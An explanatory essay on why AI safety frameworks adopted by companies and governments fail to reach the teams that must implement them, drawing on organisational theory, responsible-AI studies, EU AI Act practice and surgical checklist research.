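# Why adopted AI safety frameworks fail to reach the teams that must carry them out

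## Safety frameworks, the teams that carry them out, and the kinds of gap between them

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company's leadership or a government sets out how people are to find, limit and oversee the risks of AI systems. AI companies began publishing frameworks for their most capable models in September 2023, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to have one. Adopting a framework is easier than putting it into effect, which requires engineers to build tests, product managers to leave time for them, on-call staff to know whom to call when a safeguard fails, and civil servants to turn a sentence in a government order into a procedure with a budget. People like these, whose daily work has to change, make up the *implementing teams*. Often their work does not change, or it changes without making anyone safer. Bad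 faith among leaders explains only some of these failures.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical corporate example of a *frontier safety framework*, a safety framework for a developer's most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is another. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reproduces the main passages of version 2 of OpenAI's framework. The three categories of severe harm that OpenAI tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For each, it defines a High and a Critical level of capability. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and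 at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. The company's leadership adopts the framework. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, does much of the interpreting, because it reviews and approves the threat models (the accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm). Researchers and engineers then have to run the tests and build the safeguards.

Governments adopt frameworks too. A recent Trump administration executive order created a voluntary regime for frontier models in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the order leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set how much training compute brings a model under the regime. The director must do this before an agency can apply the order or a developer can tell whether it is covered.

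California took a mixed approach with SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026. Large frontier developers must write, carry out and publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Each company chooses what its framework contains, and public bodies then verify its claims about its risks and practices (Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

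Most companies that use AI don't train frontier models. Their nearest equivalent to carrying out a frontier safety framework is *responsible AI work*, meaning company work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in AI products. Much of the evidence about what happens to rules inside companies comes from studies of this work, and applying it to frontier developers requires some care.

### From adopted text to daily work

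Adopting a safety framework makes a model safer only after several further steps. For example, the leadership of a hypothetical developer has adopted the sentence "we will not release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless our safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently".

Nobody can carry out that sentence until someone turns it into a requirement specific enough that two colleagues would agree on whether the company has met it. The requirement has to specify which tests to run, on which version of the model, and what score counts as a danger sign. It then needs an *owner*, the named person or team answerable for carrying it out. The owner breaks it into tasks, such as hiring biologists, writing test questions, booking computing time and scheduling all of this before the launch date.

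Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model or product, delay it, or strengthen its safeguards. Many tie that decision to a *release gate*, a point in development that a model or product may not pass until it meets stated conditions. A gate works only if somebody has the *decision right*, the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop a release. Companies often give this authority to a committee, which may turn out to be an *inactive committee*, one with a safety remit on paper that never formed, does not meet, or decides nothing. The last step is to check whether the developer ran the tests and enforced the gate. Regulators and outside auditors can do this, or the company can run an *internal audit*, in which staff independent of the work examine it and report to the board or a senior officer.

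The chain runs from adopted text to requirement, owner, task, decision and check. A break anywhere in it can mean that the model goes untested or that the test has no consequences. Outsiders can usually read the text and see that the company has released a model, but they mostly can't see the steps in between unless the company describes them.

### Why organisations adopt rules and then shield work from them

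*Decoupling* is the separation of an organisation's formal policy from what its members do. The classic account is Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that organisations create offices, procedures and rules partly because society expects them to. Earlier theorists had mostly assumed that the purpose was to help coordinate complicated work. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion reinforce a society's settled ideas about what a properly run organisation looks like. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings money, support and some protection when things go wrong, while one without them looks negligent. In one of the paper's examples, a firm needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the signs.

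Organisations shield daily work from the rules they are expected to adopt because the two conflict. The rules are general and the work is specific, so following a rule to the letter will sometimes obstruct the job. The rules also come from different sources and contradict one another. An organisation that inspected itself closely would mostly produce a public record of its own inconsistency, so it has reason to avoid doing so. Managers delegate the work to professionals and leave them to it. They state goals that are hard to miss (hospitals promise treatment rather than a cure), play down data on results, and rely on colleagues to sort out contradictions informally. Outsiders such as boards, accreditors and government agencies tend to cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, since inspection would signal distrust.

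Meyer and Rowan did not call this fraud. The people involved assume one another's good faith, and many work hard behind the scenes to make things work. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Their paper is theoretical, with six propositions and some ideas for testing them.

Westphal and Zajac's later study, *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed large US corporations that adopted programmes to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted proof that companies had their managers under control. Some firms bought the shares, while others left the programme largely symbolic. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways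 and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. An AI safety rule may likewise go unfulfilled without anyone having intended that.

The theory fits best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observe that a high school graduate is harder to discredit than a car, which a customer can inspect. An AI model's safety is also hard to judge, because a catastrophe that did not happen leaves very little to measure.

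In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two kinds of decoupling: a *policy–practice gap*, where people do not carry out an existing rule, and a *means–ends gap*, where they carry it out but the intended result does not follow. They argue that attention to the first has obscured the second, which is more prevalent and more consequential. They link the shift towards means–ends gaps to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organisations to bring practice into line with policy. Organisations then monitor and evaluate activities whose connection to the goal is unclear. Bromley and Powell describe the results as increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from the core goal.

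Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, apply both ideas to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. A company may adopt a red-teaming policy but hold back on carrying it out because the results could embarrass it. Or it may do the red teaming but focus on completing the process and miss real risks. This is their interpretation of earlier research, given before they present their own 17 interviews with practitioners in China, so it is better treated as a plausible hypothesis than as a measurement.

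Trying to close one of the two gaps can also make the other harder to close. A company that wants proof of compliance will favour tests that are easy to specify and count, which may not be the tests that reveal most about the danger.

### Four ways to fall short

Four cases are worth separating because each needs a different fix. Suppose the leaders of a company that sells a coding assistant adopt a framework to keep the assistant from helping criminals write malware.

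One possible gap is that the framework's text is too weak. Suppose the leadership has promised to "consider" malware testing "where appropriate". Before a launch, the team can consider the testing, decide it isn't appropriate, and launch without it while still complying with the framework. Better execution wouldn't help, but outside groups that grade published frameworks could find the flaw from the text alone.

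In a policy–practice gap, the framework's text is strong but nobody carries it out. For example, the text may require a malware test before every release, but no team has the test on its task list, and the company ships eleven untested versions in a year. Closing this gap means assigning owners further down the chain and giving them the time and authority to do the work.

Now suppose the team does run the test before every release, and the assistant refuses all 200 requests in it. Criminals still get their malware by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces, which the test never tried. An auditor who checks only whether the team ran the test will find full compliance. Only evidence about outcomes exposes this means–ends gap.

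In the remaining case, the company rewrites the framework to match practice. For example, a framework might require a test before every release, while the team has only ever tested the two big releases each year. At the annual review, the leadership changes "every release" to "every major release", which closes the gap without changing what the engineers do. Such a change can be sensible, since some rules turn out to be pointless once people try to follow them, so it has to be judged by the reasons for it. But someone who reads only the current version will not know that the rule changed. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, including a version 3.0 in February 2026 and four smaller updates after it. The number of versions alone does not show whether the company was learning from experience or retreating from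 its commitments, but it does mean that any claim that Anthropic follows its policy needs to specify the version. Companies also make some changes without announcing them, and *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure these in the frameworks of frontier developers.

### Window dressing or aspiration

A company that publishes a rule it does not yet follow may be accused of window dressing. The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further, arguing that talk can replace action. In one of his examples, an organisation sets up a council for gender equality, which reassures everybody that someone is dealing with the matter and so lets the organisation put off acting.

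*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) defends the opposite view, that a difference between words and deeds is not necessarily bad and can stimulate improvement. The paper is about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the commitments companies make on matters such as the environment and labour conditions. It defines *aspirational talk* as an organisation's description of itself that its current practices cannot yet live up to. Once the description is public, critics can quote it, employees can invoke it, and competitors may feel obliged to match it.

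*Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), by the same three scholars, gives cases on both sides. One study of Shell found that the company's talk of sustainable development forced it into dialogue with its critics and that it eventually revised its actions. At the drug company Novo Nordisk, CSR managers acted as internal activists and changed how other managers understood the issues. On the other side, chocolate makers including Hershey, Mars and Nestlé all declared support for ending child slavery while child labour remained the basis of cheap cocoa production in West Africa. Christensen and colleagues concede that aspirations may sometimes offset the need to act, but they argue that talk changes practice if people inside and outside the organisation take the goal seriously, tolerate the gap between talk and action for a while, and demand follow-up.

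Employees also hear what their company says about itself. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, describes how staff disengage when managers keep repeating a flattering account of the company that staff can see is untrue. This would be damaging for a safety framework, since the staff have to carry it out.

The two views can't be told apart on the day of adoption, when both predict that the text will promise more than the company does in practice. They can be told apart later. If aspirations pull practice forward, practice should move closer to the original wording. For example, commitments would get owners, tests would get budgets, and somebody would delay a release and cite the framework as the reason. If the framework is window dressing, practice would stay the same, critics would go quiet, and dates would slip or the company would soften the wording.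 The comparison has to use the original wording because a company can also make the text match its practice by rewriting the text. Even if practice improves, the company might have changed it for commercial or legal reasons. Stronger evidence would be a comparison with a similar developer that made no such promise, or records of staff using the text to win an argument they would otherwise have lost.

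This test works only if the framework is precise enough for a company to fail it. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), Christensen and colleagues point out that most corporate social responsibility (CSR) statements are too vague for an audience to judge what conduct would satisfy them. A company is easier to hold to account when its framework defines thresholds and dates. In California, a large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance also risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That should discourage empty promises, but it may also lead lawyers to promise only what the company already does, which would make the framework weak even if the company follows it.

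### How common frameworks are, and how well companies think they work

Having a safety framework no longer distinguishes one leading AI developer from another. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frontier frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) also gives a count of at least twelve, more than double the number a year earlier. By then, twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and included a promise to publish a framework. At least eight of those signatories were missing from METR's list. All twelve published frameworks cover deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine state conditions for halting deployment, and only eight state conditions for halting development.

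No comparable count exists of frameworks that work. The closest is a survey of companies in general, most of which presumably use AI but do not build frontier models. *The AI Governance Gap*, published in May 2026 by the AAA-ICDR Institute, reports the answers of 500 general counsel, technology leaders and other senior executives at organisations with yearly revenue of at least $100 million. The institute belongs to the American Arbitration Association, which provides dispute-resolution services. Of these organisations, 87% had formal AI governance principles or policies, and 22% said their structures worked effectively in practice. Another 56% reported good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20% reported a significant gap between policies and practices.

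The 22% may cover only organisations that had a formal policy, because the three answers add up to 98% even though 13% of the organisations had no such policy to describe. If so, about 19% of all organisations had an effective policy, which is still roughly one in five.

Other answers suggest where frameworks fail to reach teams. Respondents located the failures in incident response and escalation (58%), risk classification (57%) and the definition of technical requirements (57%). About 72% of organisations applied governance during development and testing, but only 37% did so when deciding whether a system was ready to deploy. The institute also concludes that resources are not the problem, because only 6% of respondents chose adequate resources as the main difference between effective and ineffective governance. That conclusion seems premature, because the respondents are largely the people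 who set the budgets, and a low rank among several factors does not show that the teams below them had enough staff.

These findings are all self-reported. The institute's summary doesn't give a response rate or explain how it recruited the 500, and each respondent decided what "effectively" meant. Executives may overrate their own programmes, or underrate them to argue for more support, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. The answers are also much better evidence of the policy–practice gap than of the means–ends gap, because an executive whose staff follow every rule would probably tick "effective" without knowing whether the rules prevent any harm. Finally, the respondents were the leaders who adopt frameworks, and an engineer or on-call manager at the same company might have answered differently.

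## How a written safety rule becomes a task for engineers

Executives in the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey named defining technical requirements as one of the weak points. At this stage, somebody has to work out what a sentence adopted by the leadership requires engineers to build, run and keep. The full conversion has six steps: a principle, a specific requirement, a test with a pass mark, an owner, a place in the development workflow, and stored evidence of the result.

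### One rule taken through the six steps

Suppose the company with the coding assistant has a framework containing the sentence "assess the model for serious misuse before release". (The company and its numbers are hypothetical.)

The principle alone leaves almost every detail of how to assess the model undecided. One engineer might spend an afternoon asking the assistant for viruses, another might hire outside security experts for a month, and both could truthfully report that they had assessed the model. The principle is still worth keeping because attackers change their methods, and a team that has a list of test questions but no record of their purpose will keep asking them after they are no longer relevant.

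A specific requirement removes most of the choices. The company might require staff to measure how often a person who can't program could get working ransomware from each new version, including minor updates, before customers receive it. The measurement must cover both single requests and long conversations, with the same safeguards that customers will have. This specifies the harm, the attacker, the versions and the set-up. Teams that skip this step tend to start from whatever test is available and may miss how criminals work, as the earlier test of 200 requests did.

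Security specialists then write the test. They try many times to get ransomware out of the assistant, and run any code it produces on an isolated machine to see whether it works. The pass mark might be a true success rate below 0.1%. This number determines how many attempts the test needs. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence (the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05). So after 200 attempts without a success, the rate could still be 1.5%, and at that rate a criminal who tried 100 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and the attempts must resemble what criminals do. If the company sets no pass mark beforehand, the people who want to launch can decide what counts as a good result after they have seen it.

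The grading can also go wrong. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes work by Bena and colleagues in which language models used as graders changed their judgments when the researchers reordered equivalent material. With a grader like that, a version could fail a test and later pass it without any change to the model.

Next the test needs an owner, such as the head of security testing, with a budget for the specialists' time and a deputy to cover holidays. Otherwise the security and product teams may each assume that the other is running the test.

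The workflow step sets when the test happens and what triggers it. A test with no place in the schedule tends to happen the night before launch, when the team has no time for repairs and can only dispute a bad result. In the example, the test starts when engineers mark a version as a candidate for release, and the schedule allows four days for it, plus time for repairs. The result then feeds into the company's release gate.

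Finally, the company stores the version number, the safeguard settings, the assistant's answers, the score, the pass mark at the time, and the name of the person who accepted the result. If an incident happens six months later, investigators can tell whether customers used the version that staff tested. Engineers can make the record harder to fake by storing a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file.

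### What 161 studies found

The broadest source of evidence on how often companies complete these steps is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computer-science and general databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Each study had to collect data from people who work on AI in industry, through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods. Two of the reviewers annotated the papers, and the whole team grouped the findings into themes. The field is young, with the two earliest papers dating from 2019 and 49 published in 2024.

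The review suggests that responsible AI work is becoming better established. In the earlier studies, it depended on individual enthusiasts, and developers came across bias by accident or started checking for it after an informal chat at work. Since about 2023, researchers have found dedicated jobs, established procedures for fairness testing, mandatory checklists, internal audits and steering committees. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people in different studies, which is a weak way to measure change. Vaast's study provides stronger evidence because it followed up in 2023 with the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020, who reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

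More formal roles and policies have not made the rules much easier to use. More than 100 of the papers, from the earliest to those of 2025, report that tools, guidelines and policies are too abstract for the daily work of designing and building AI. Bughin, who surveyed over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found that organisations struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of development. Most of the tools check a finished model's outputs and offer little help with earlier choices, such as how to label the data.

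Balayn and colleagues observed that many practitioners who had no specific requirement to test against ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit. They did not understand what the measures meant, and they used the ones they had picked to justify the model. Fairness measures can conflict, so a team that runs enough of them has a good chance of finding one that makes its product look fair.

Better wording would solve only part of the problem, because an engineer with a clear requirement but too little time and no grasp of the statistics will still produce a poor test. More than 120 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, leaving it short of staff and time. More than 120 report that even the people assigned to the work often lack the necessary expertise or training.

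That 120 papers mention a problem doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies have it. Researchers often ask similar people similar questions, and those who agree to talk about obstacles may have met more of them. Only nine papers include participants from Asia. All nine reviewers have published studies of this kind and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field from the inside but also have some stake in its conclusions.

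A bigger weakness is the literature's reliance on interviews, which 106 papers used. Three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two reported controlled experiments. The literature therefore provides good evidence of what practitioners believe gets in their way, but little evidence of which remedy would help.

Most of the studies also concern older, predictive systems. Deng and colleagues are unsure whether the findings hold for generative AI, and they call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers a neighbouring group, developers who build software on models that somebody else trained. From 18 interviews and 86 survey responses, it concludes that these developers are well aware of safety concerns but that their practice varies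 widely because they lack concrete guidelines and policies. Their practice is weakest early on, when they choose a model. The researchers contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 13 of them gave interviews. If those 13 cared more about safety than the rest, practice among other developers may be worse.

One remedy in the review is co-design, in which a tool's future users help make it. Deng and colleagues count 19 papers that propose tools for a particular application, industry or stage of development, and researchers designed many of these tools with practitioners. Wang and colleagues worked with ten industry practitioners on Farsight, a tool that helps people spot possible harms while they are still sketching out a product. Together with developers and compliance specialists, Bogucka and colleagues made a template for assessing an AI system's impact, and users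 praised it as practical. Their praise is a reasonable early sign, but it doesn't show whether the template changes what a company releases.

### A charter for more than 50 business units

Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational whose businesses include retail and hospitality. They don't name the company, but five of them work at the luxury group LVMH and the rest at Stanford. The company has more than 50 business units, each with its own data systems and authority over AI. Head office had issued a charter that formally applied to every unit, with principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. The units were supposed to work out how to comply, and head office was still developing a way to check whether they had.

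The assessment began in June 2024 and was planned to run until May 2025. The researchers took the group's AI systems in batches, starting with risky or frequently used ones, such as product recommendation and sales forecasting. They interviewed staff at head office and in the units, collected written answers, and read the documentation. They did not examine code or measure how the models performed, so their findings cover working practices but not product safety.

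In practice the charter was only advice. Its influence on a unit depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether somebody there championed it. The group had tools for testing fairness and explaining a model's outputs, but teams could not connect them to the charter. When teams asked which measures mattered for their system, they often got no clear answer. Some units put fairness measures into their routine evaluation, while others looked only at performance. In terms of the six steps, the group had principles and tests but lacked the specific requirements that should have linked them.

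Practice looked more consistent in units that had defined who was responsible for documentation, review or monitoring. Staff were also more likely to use tools built into the platforms where they already developed models. Both observations fit the six steps, but neither establishes a cause. Good management, for example, might explain both a unit's clear roles and its good testing.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a three-layer framework in which head office would set a few minimum standards for all units, a central team would supply tools and training, and each unit would apply the standards to its own systems and report incidents. Nobody has tested the framework yet, but it has a practical advantage in this company, where units had developed more than half of their AI systems jointly with head office. Head office could work out a requirement once for a shared system, and every unit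 that uses the system could then apply it.

### Turning the EU AI Act into tickets

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives a closer view of this conversion, starting from a law, at a startup that makes training and support software for industrial workplaces. The company had about ten people in development and related roles, and Jarvers was both a researcher and its AI governance officer. Its products were not in the Act's high-risk categories, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case that changed. The company already held a certificate for its AI management system, but getting certified hadn't made the engineers aware of what the law requires of each product.

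Jarvers first reduced the relevant articles of the Act to 14 requirements, with advice from legal scholars, and worked with the chief technology officer to adapt them to the company. In November 2025 eight employees, seven of them engineers or developers, met for 90 minutes. In three groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement, what their product needed, and how they might meet both the requirement and the product's needs. They then placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort. Afterwards Jarvers and the technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan and entered the actions as tickets in the software the developers used for all their other work.

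Article 12, on logging, was the easiest rule to turn into an engineering task. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace problems. The engineers already wanted better records because customers described errors incompletely. Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records what goes into and comes out of a language model, in about 32 person-hours over two days. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer deadline was close. The tool worked and soon helped with customer support.

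For certain high-risk systems, the article also requires the log to identify the people who verified a result. The startup's log identified only the customer's organisation. This did not break the law, because the company's products were not high-risk. Adding the names would mean changing how users log in, and might conflict with privacy. A test such as "the log names the person who checked each result" might have exposed the problem before the developers settled on a design.

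The company already met some of the other requirements. For example, an audit of whether its chatbot told users that they were dealing with an AI took two hours and led to no product changes. The developers saw others as paperwork. The governance officer spent about eight hours with them on architecture diagrams for the technical documentation, and they judged the benefit beyond compliance negligible. The developers gave high ratings to requirements that helped users or themselves, and low ratings to those that mainly helped auditors and regulators. That is awkward for safety frameworks, because outsiders can check compliance only if somebody inside the company produces the evidence that these developers valued least.

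After the workshop, one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources. Another complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". The study followed participants for eight weeks and had no comparison team. Participants answered under their own names to a colleague whose job was to make governance succeed. The study shows that a small team can quickly turn a law into scheduled work, but it provides much less evidence about whether the work will last.

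The logging case also suggests that the six steps don't always happen in order, since the engineers wanted the tool before they learned that a law called for something similar. This supports the view of Ruster and Davis, cited by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, who did fieldwork in three AI startups and concluded that principles and practices continuously shape each other, with no gap between them. The six steps are best treated as a list of what must exist by the end, whatever order a team works in.

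### Rules that a computer can enforce

Tickets still rely on somebody to do them. The rule can instead be written as code, so that the release software checks it. The coding-assistant company could program its release system to block any version that scores above 0.1% on the ransomware test. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms in machine learning production, the work of deploying models and keeping them running.

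In these designs, engineers turn a legal or ethical obligation into a technical control, write a check for it, and have the system store the result. Butt and colleagues propose a version that fails closed, meaning that missing evidence blocks a release just as a bad result does. In an ordinary system, a forgotten test raises no alarm. Eraganeni's design adds fairness checks and human approval only for high-risk models.

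A computer can enforce a rule only if someone has made it exact, and Nirujan and colleagues call the difficulty of doing this the "policy-to-code gap". A policy that requires "fairness" doesn't specify which groups to compare, what measure to use or how large a difference should stop a release. People answer those questions differently, but their disagreement isn't visible in the code, which contains only the chosen number. Coded rules also become outdated when the law, the model or the data changes.

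Ordinary practice lags far behind the designs. Foalem and colleagues looked at 85 collaborative open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers had the right tools installed, but they mostly logged training scores and technical settings, and rarely stored evidence such as fairness measures or privacy parameters. Zampetti and colleagues studied 53,925 open-source repositories and found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for monitoring a model after release. Companies' private code may differ, but this preference for tools with immediate benefits matches what the startup's developers said.

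Automatic checks can also create work that people learn to avoid. Leest and colleagues found that badly tuned monitoring produces many alarms with little guidance on how to respond, and that some teams end up ignoring or disabling the monitoring. Bhat and colleagues tried a gentler approach with DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to write documentation in the same program where they write code.

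Two reviewers independently decided which full papers to include in the review, and their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the conflicts by discussion, but another team might have chosen a noticeably different set of 44. Many of the included studies propose designs or prototypes, and few examine a mechanism in long-term use at a real company.

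### Surgical checklists as a measured case

None of this research can show whether a safety rule reduces harm once it has been properly turned into a task. Surgery can help answer that question because hospitals count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist turns the vague principle that surgical teams should communicate and be consistent into 19 items, each with a set point in the team's work. According to the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop the checklist, the surgical team pauses three times to discuss matters such as the surgeon's plan: before the patient goes to sleep, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

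*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half. Many countries adopted the checklist quickly, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) surveyed the province's acute care hospitals about when they had adopted a checklist, and used administrative records to compare outcomes before and after at 101 of them. The patient numbers below for the eight hospitals come from Psych Safety's *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, and those for Ontario come from *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse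 Outcomes*.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario, 101 hospitals (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,360 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% (P = 0.003) | 0.71% to 0.65% (P = 0.13) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% (P < 0.001) | 3.86% to 3.82% (P = 0.29) |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. According to Global News, the study's lead author suggested that earlier claims for the checklist might have been overstated. Defenders of the checklist replied that the study was too small, and that hospitals had introduced it badly and hadn't really used it.

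Gawande argued, as Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* summarises it, that the study may have included too few operations, that the cases may not have been complex enough, and that three months may have been too short. The study's margin of error partly supports this. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Ontario's checklists could therefore have cut deaths by a fifth, a worthwhile reduction, or done nothing. But a cut of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, lies far outside the interval. For complications the interval runs from 0.90 to 1.03, so the largest plausible reduction is about 10%, compared with 36% in 2009. Ontario's patients also started at lower risk, which left less to prevent.

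Whether teams actually use the checklist is harder to settle. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but Lucian Leape doubted such reports in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A team can tick 19 boxes without holding the conversations they stand for. In *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist*, a survey of Ethiopian health facilities, 23 of the 135 facilities that used the checklist recorded a death around the time of surgery, compared with 13 of the 30 that did not use it. The difference is large, but facilities that use checklists may also be better run in other ways.

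Jason Leitch of Scotland's National Health Service blamed poor implementation in Ontario, and cited a 23% fall in surgical deaths in Scotland over six years. But Scotland had used several measures at once, so how much the checklist contributed is unknown. Even with training, results can be mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American study by Tillman and colleagues that added team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths went from 0.9% to 1%. A later programme in South Carolina offered hospitals help with training and with adapting the checklist to their own routines. Deaths fell at the hospitals that completed it, compared with others in the state, but these hospitals had volunteered, and hospitals that finish a demanding programme are probably unusual.

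The two main readings of Ontario correspond to the two gaps in the first section. On Leape's reading, the province had a policy–practice gap, because staff filled in the forms but skipped the conversations. The lead author's reading implies a means–ends gap, in which surgeons used the checklist but it did less than people had hoped. Nobody can tell from self-reported compliance which reading is right. An AI company would be equally unable to tell which gap it had if it asked teams whether they ran the misuse test but never looked at the stored results. It should also expect a rule to do less when every team has to adopt it than it did among the enthusiasts who tried it first.

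The comparison has limits. Ontario's study had nearly 800 deaths to count before adoption, whereas a serious misuse of an AI model might not occur, or might not come to light, for years. Researchers could count common harms such as privacy leaks in the same way, but not catastrophes. Surgery also changes slowly, while a developer may replace its model within months and need a new test. But software can run a misuse test without a tired team having to remember it, and can record exactly what happened.

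AI companies could also run a better study than Ontario's. A company with more than 50 business units could introduce a new requirement in half of them, chosen at random, and compare how many faults reach customers in each half over the following year. For common faults, this would separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of being a well-run unit. Neither the surgical studies described here nor the studies of the multinational and the startup could do that.

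## Coordination between teams that share a safety duty

The head of security testing owns the ransomware test at the coding-assistant company but can't run it alone. The infrastructure team has to supply isolated machines, and the product team has to stop changing the candidate version for four days. The lawyers have to approve the handling of working malware, and the on-call staff have to know what to do if something goes wrong at night. Even if all of them support the test, the company may still release the assistant without running it. Incident response and escalation, which executives in the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey named as a weak point, also usually involve several teams.

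Sometimes nobody is sure who owns a task, for instance when the framework makes the security and infrastructure teams jointly responsible for isolating the test machines. Waiting for sign-offs causes trouble even when everyone knows their job. Twelve consecutive sign-offs of three working days each take more than seven weeks, which leaves less time for the test if the launch date doesn't move.

In other cases, someone notices a danger but can't stop the work, and the person who could stop it doesn't hear about the danger. The rule itself may also leave out some systems, for example by requiring monitoring for products that customers use but not for an unreleased research model with the same abilities.

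### The arithmetic of many agreements

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) is the best-known study of willing partners who get almost nothing done. It follows a US Economic Development Administration project to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. The agency would fund an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. As O'Toole recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the money was available, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give their approval and then keep to what they had agreed.

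If a project needs *n* independent agreements and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95, that chance is about 0.54 for 12 agreements and 0.03 for 70. For a 90% chance that all 70 succeed, each would have to succeed about 99.85% of the time.

In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Bowen (1982) extended the same probability calculation and reached a much more optimistic result. People who meet a refusal can try again. If the second attempt also has a 95% chance of success, both attempts fail only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Each agreement then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of reaching all 70 rises from 3% to about 84%. People can also bundle the 70 agreements into ten packages. If each package still has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

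Bowen's other tactics are to start a bandwagon, in which early agreements make later ones more likely, and to reduce the policy so that it needs fewer agreements. Reducing a safety rule is risky because the part hardest to agree on may be the part that protects people. The coding-assistant company could avoid a lot of negotiation by dropping long conversations from its ransomware test, but criminals would still use them.

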